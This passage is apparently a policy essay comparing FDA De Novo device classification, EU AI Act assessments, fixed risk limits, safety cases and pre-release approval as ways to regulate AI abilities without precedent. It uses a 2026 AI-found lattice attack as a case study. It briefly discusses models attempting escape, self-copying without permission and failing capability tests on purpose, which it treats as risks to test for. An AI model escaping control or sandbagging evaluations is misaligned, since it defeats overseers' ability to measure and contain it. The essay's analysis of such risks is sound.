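The FDA's *De Novo Classification Process (Evaluation of Automatic Class III Designation)* (2021) explains that new types of device go into Class III automatically, "regardless of the level of risk they pose". If a company invented a mouthguard that lights up when a rugby player may have a concussion, and nobody had sold anything like it, the mouthguard would start out in Class III, along with silicone breast implants.

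Until 1997, a device with no predecessor usually had to go through premarket approval, which is a lot of work for a simple device. Congress then added De Novo classification so that the FDA and manufacturers would not waste resources on devices that simpler controls could keep reasonably safe.

The manufacturer has to make its case directly, and it must explain all the probable health risks that it knows about, or reasonably should, and how to control each one. For the mouthguard, the worst risk is probably that the light stays off when it should come on, because a player with a concussion might then go back onto the field. The company might follow 600 players for a season and check the light against doctors' diagnoses. The FDA's *De Novo Classification Request*, a page of instructions for manufacturers, states that the agency grants the request if the evidence shows that the controls give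 reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness and that the probable benefits outweigh the probable risks.

If the evidence is inconclusive, the FDA will generally decline the De Novo request. The device then stays in Class III, and the company can't sell it. A manufacturer also generally can't switch to De Novo if its device has a suitable predicate and the FDA refused clearance only because the test results were inadequate.

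Once the evidence exists, the process can take months rather than years. The FDA has 120 days by law to decide, although its own goal is 150 days of review.

A successful De Novo device becomes a predicate, and the next company's mouthguard only has to be equivalent to the first. This starts a new chain of comparisons, but from a device whose risks somebody has examined. The FDA also publishes a summary of the evidence and sets any special controls for all devices of that type. Those controls can prevent predicate creep if they set a fixed standard, such as detecting 90% of concussions.

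The strict default inadvertently gives manufacturers a good reason to describe new devices as old ones, which may partly explain why they seldom use De Novo. But the FDA makes the final decision on whether the predicate is good enough.

### What happens to a new kind of AI model

US law has no such default for general-purpose AI models. A model doesn't go into a stricter class just because it can do something no earlier model or person could do, and a developer unsure how dangerous the new ability is can usually release the model anyway. Some developers take precautions when they are unsure, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4, but that was the company's own policy.

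The EU is stricter about some AI systems. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity in the European AI Act* (Ferrario, 2026) describes how providers of "high-risk" systems must have them assessed before sale and again after any "substantial modification". This is closer to De Novo than to 510(k), because the provider has to show that its own system meets the requirements. But a system counts as high-risk because of its purpose, such as deciding which emergency patients need treatment first, regardless of whether it has a predecessor.

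It can also be hard to tell when a modified system has become a new one. Ferrario imagines a hospital whose AI system sorts emergency patients by priority. During an outbreak of a respiratory disease, the provider retrains it overnight for about a month and adds rules to make it fairer to different age groups. Its accuracy remains stable, and the provider insists it is the same system. Many of the doctors think it is a different one and want a full reassessment. Ferrario argues that a system stays the same only if it keeps its function, its requirements for working properly and how well it meets them. By that standard the doctors are probably right, because the new fairness rules changed the requirements.

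A rule modeled on device law would have a more basic problem with AI models, because the developer may not know what is new. The maker of the mouthguard designed it to detect concussions and can tell the FDA so. AI developers discover many of a model's abilities after training it, as Lee and colleagues point out, and some dangerous behavior appears only under conditions close to real use. A user might find a new ability six months after release, when nobody has modified the model and no new review is due.

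The FDA also judges novelty partly by a device's intended use, but the most worrying uses of an AI model are ones its developer never intended. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, most organizations don't systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems. A default like the FDA's would therefore work for AI only if developers had to search for new abilities before release and again afterward.

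### A new attack on lattice cryptography

In November 2026, cryptographers had to judge an AI result that had no real precedent, and they managed it without relying on one.

A large quantum computer, if somebody built one, could break much of the encryption that protects the internet. Post-quantum cryptography is meant to resist such an attack. NIST has adopted two standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, that are based on lattices. A lattice is a regular grid of points, here in hundreds of dimensions. To break the encryption, an attacker would have to solve a problem about the grid that seems to take an impossibly long time.

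On November 30, Anthropic published a new quantum attack on some lattice problems. *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026) reports that the company found the attack with unreleased Claude models. Two weeks before publication, Anthropic shared the results with several members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of outside experts. The group published its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) on the same day Anthropic published the results.

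At first sight the attack looks alarming. If *n* is the size of each structured block in the lattice, and the number of blocks stays the same, the number of steps grows roughly like

*n*^(log *n*)

and not exponentially. Leaving out constants and using logarithms to base 2, doubling *n* from 256 to 512 makes this attack about 131,000 times as long. If the work instead doubled every time *n* rose by 1, the same change would make it about 10⁷⁷ times as long. Designers who relied on larger blocks for extra security would get far less of it than they expected.

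But the formula describes how quickly the number of operations the attack needs grows, and it leaves out enormous constants. CIRG estimated that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, roughly a 1 followed by 301 zeros, would be far too few to break the smallest versions of the two standards. The stronger versions also keep *n* at 256 and add more blocks, which doesn't favor the attack.

The panel found that the new attack needs vastly more computation than the best earlier attacks on the same standards. This was reassuring only because cryptographers had already estimated how much computation the earlier attacks needed and knew that those were far beyond practical reach too. If the earlier attacks had been practical, a slower one might have been practical as well. The panel therefore had a measured baseline, which most preamendment devices do not provide.

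Because the panel examined the attack itself, it could also give specific advice. It recommended continuing the move to post-quantum systems, since a quantum computer could break existing systems with far fewer resources than the new attack requires. It suggested using the highest security level an application can support, combining systems based on different mathematics, and making each system easy to replace. It expects someone to improve the attack soon but doesn't know whether the improvements will make the standards any easier to break.

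NIST (2026) reached a similar conclusion on December 3, saying that it had assessed the results and remained confident in its standards. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, the cryptography engineer Valsorda (2026) even found the attack encouraging, reasoning that AI companies are evidently looking for weaknesses in the standards and that this was the best they had found.

It is fair to count an unsuccessful search as evidence, but its strength depends on how hard the searchers looked and whether they published their best result. Finding nothing in a year is much stronger evidence than finding nothing in an afternoon. CIRG asked AI companies to disclose what they try, which systems withstand it and how much effort they spend on each, which would let outsiders judge how thorough a search was.

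Judging the attack by its nearest precedent would have been less reliable. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes two earlier results. One significantly weakened HAWK, a post-quantum digital signature scheme, and the other was a new attack on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither affected any system in production. Someone who expected later discoveries to follow the same pattern would have been right about the lattice attack but wrong about what came next.

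Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced on December 5 that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that now protects the internet. These weaknesses are separate from the lattice results and don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards. The companies had told the US government about them and plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by mid-2027, several years ahead of schedule. On December 2, the US cybersecurity and intelligence agencies ONCD, NSA, and CISA had said that the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat", while urging a faster upgrade.

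People outside can't check that judgment. The companies are withholding their methods, for good reason, and Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, understands that the experts who know the details have had to promise secrecy. Valsorda inferred from the wording of the NSA's advice that 256-bit elliptic curves, a common family of systems, are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. He may well be right, but direct assessment is only as convincing as the evidence people can see, and outsiders can't follow the agencies' reasoning the way anyone can follow CIRG's reasoning about lattices.

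The cryptographers also had an easier job than someone who has to assess a whole AI model. They had a finished attack and a defined target, and they could count the operations the attack needed. They didn't have to estimate what the same model would discover next year, which can't be measured by counting operations.

### Fixed limits

If a new ability has no baseline, a regulator can compare it with a limit instead. The limit may be on risk, such as a maximum yearly chance of a disaster, or on capability, such as a ban on releasing models that can copy themselves to other computers without permission. Capability is easier to test, but Touzet and colleagues stress that it is only an input. A test score doesn't show who would misuse the ability or what would stop them.

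*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations* calls for limits with a margin of safety. For open-weight models, it suggests setting them well below human expert level, perhaps at half of it. That makes sense for abilities people already have, but when nobody has the ability, there is no expert level to measure against, so the limit has to describe the dangerous act itself.

It also recommends testing more people when a result is too uncertain to conclude that the model is within the limit. Suppose the limit on uplift is 10 percentage points, and a trial finds an average of 6, with a 95% interval from 1 to 11. The average is under the limit, but the top of the interval is over it. Requiring more testing in such cases is a good rule because it stops a developer from passing by running a small study.

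Even a large study may not be enough for rare events. If a model makes no attempt to escape in 1,000 tests, the true rate could still be about 3 in 1,000. Over 10 million tasks a year, that would be 30,000 attempts. If the limit on loss of control is low enough, testing alone can't show that a model meets it, so the developer also has to argue that it does.

Touzet and colleagues propose that developers map out how a hazard could lead to harm and estimate each step, that independent experts audit the work, and that regulators compare the result with a level of risk that society has chosen beforehand. In the five industries they reviewed, including nuclear power and aviation, regulators combine such estimates with guarantees against certain unacceptable events. AI developers can't yet offer many guarantees like these because nobody can fully determine what a model has learned, so Touzet and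 colleagues want more research into AI systems whose safety people can prove.

### Safety cases

A developer can also make its argument in a safety case. For an ability that nobody has ever had, the simplest claim is that the new model doesn't have it either. If that is true, the model adds nothing to the risk, and the developer doesn't need a baseline. It only has to show that the model still fails when skilled testers do their best to make it succeed, and that the model isn't failing on purpose.

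Once a model has the ability, the developer has to argue from its safeguards, which is much harder. Traditional safety cases, such as those for aircraft, assume a precise specification and known ways of failing, and AI models have neither. Lee and colleagues note that where there are no known right answers to test against, safety cases for AI tend to resort to the claim that a system is "no worse than baseline". A document that looks like direct proof of safety can therefore contain an argument from comparison, with all its usual premises.

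Touzet and colleagues add that safety cases don't try to cover every scenario or estimate how likely each one is. A developer could make an excellent case about every danger on its list, and the model could still cause harm in a way the list omits.

### Approval before release

The strictest alternative is to ban a model until a regulator has approved it. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, examine whether the system used for new drugs would suit frontier AI. They define approval regulation as a system in which the regulator requires tests before release and uses the results to decide whether to allow the release. Companies test more than they otherwise would because they need approval, and they behave well because they will need it again for future products.

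Carpenter and Ezell doubt that frontier AI meets the conditions that make this work for drugs:

- A drug is a particular molecule. Users and other companies can retrain an AI model or connect it to new tools, and it is unclear which changes make it a new product.
- Doctors know most of what can go wrong with a drug, such as liver damage, and how to measure it. With AI, experts may be unable to put probabilities on the harms they can list, and there may be others that nobody has imagined.
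- An abandoned drug can sit harmlessly on a shelf. Someone could steal an AI model that its developer never released.
- Drug regulators know which companies exist and what they are testing. Small or foreign AI developers might escape notice, although the computing power needed to train a large model makes hiding harder.

The second doubt matters most for abilities without a predecessor. Tests tend to cover dangers that somebody has already thought of. Banks went through stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis, but the tests didn't include a large enough fall in house prices. Every form of regulation has this problem, and comparison clearly does, because its list of dangers comes from the old product.

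The third doubt has become more pressing since 2024. Anthropic and OpenAI found the weaknesses in current cryptography while testing unreleased models. A regulator that waited for an application to release those models would have become involved after they had already produced something dangerous. These events also support mandatory testing, because the companies found the problem by looking for it before release.

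Enforcement would be expensive. US government agencies employ more than 60,000 bank examiners, Carpenter and Ezell note. Even the FDA has trouble getting manufacturers to keep their promises. Five years after it approved a group of new drugs in 2008, manufacturers had completed only 26 of the 85 follow-up studies they had committed to. But Carpenter and Ezell say their argument is not "an impossibility result". Better tests and a more settled industry could remove some of the obstacles.

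They are perhaps too generous to device regulation when they write that, like drug regulation, it mainly relies on required experiments before sale. That is true of premarket approval but much less so of 510(k) clearance, the stopgap that became the main route. An FDA for AI could easily develop a similar route. If hundreds of developers applied each year with models that looked much like approved ones, somebody would soon propose a shorter process for those models.

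### Is an absolute estimate just a guess?

A defender of comparison can object that this worry concerns only a few unusual cases. People use AI to write letters, fix software and read scans, all of which they did before. Even a cryptographic attack has human predecessors, since cryptographers have been breaking one another's systems for generations. The alternative to comparison is an absolute estimate of the risk of something that has never happened, which is a guess however precise the figure. AECL made a worthless estimate of this kind when it claimed that the Therac-25's computer would select the wrong energy once in 100 billion times.

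Much of this is right. Most uses of AI have a workable predecessor, and a careful comparison with it will usually be more reliable than an estimate from scratch. Supporters of fixed limits also concede part of the second point. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations* says that estimates for rare or novel catastrophes depend on debatable assumptions and may give only "a very broad plausible range".

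But a small share of uses can carry a large share of the risk. Say that ordinary mistakes by a model cause 200 deaths a year, and that the model also has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of causing a disaster that kills 100 million people. The disaster adds 1,000 expected deaths a year, five times as many as the mistakes. A company could compare every ordinary use with its predecessor, get every answer right and still leave out most of the expected harm. (The 1 in 100,000 is of course just the sort of number the defender distrusts.)

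A company that releases the model without estimating its risk is still acting as if the risk were low enough, but it hasn't written down how low it thinks the risk is. AECL's figure was bad because the company gave no justification for it, but it was in writing, so someone could have asked for one.

Direct assessment also doesn't always need a probability. CIRG counted the operations an attack on ML-KEM would need and found the number extremely high, but never estimated the chance that someone would break it. In a De Novo review, the FDA can decide that a mouthguard needs a reliable warning light without knowing exactly how many players will get concussions.

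Even a very broad range of estimates can be enough to make a decision. Suppose society won't accept more than a 1 in a million chance per year of losing control of an AI system, and experts' estimates for a new model run from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 50. The estimates differ by up to a factor of 200, but all of them put the model over the limit. If the limit falls inside the range, the estimates won't settle the decision, but they can show what to study next. In the loss-of-control example above, nearly all the uncertainty came from what happens after the company misses an attempt. Even a careful comparison of how often two models make such attempts would not have measured that.
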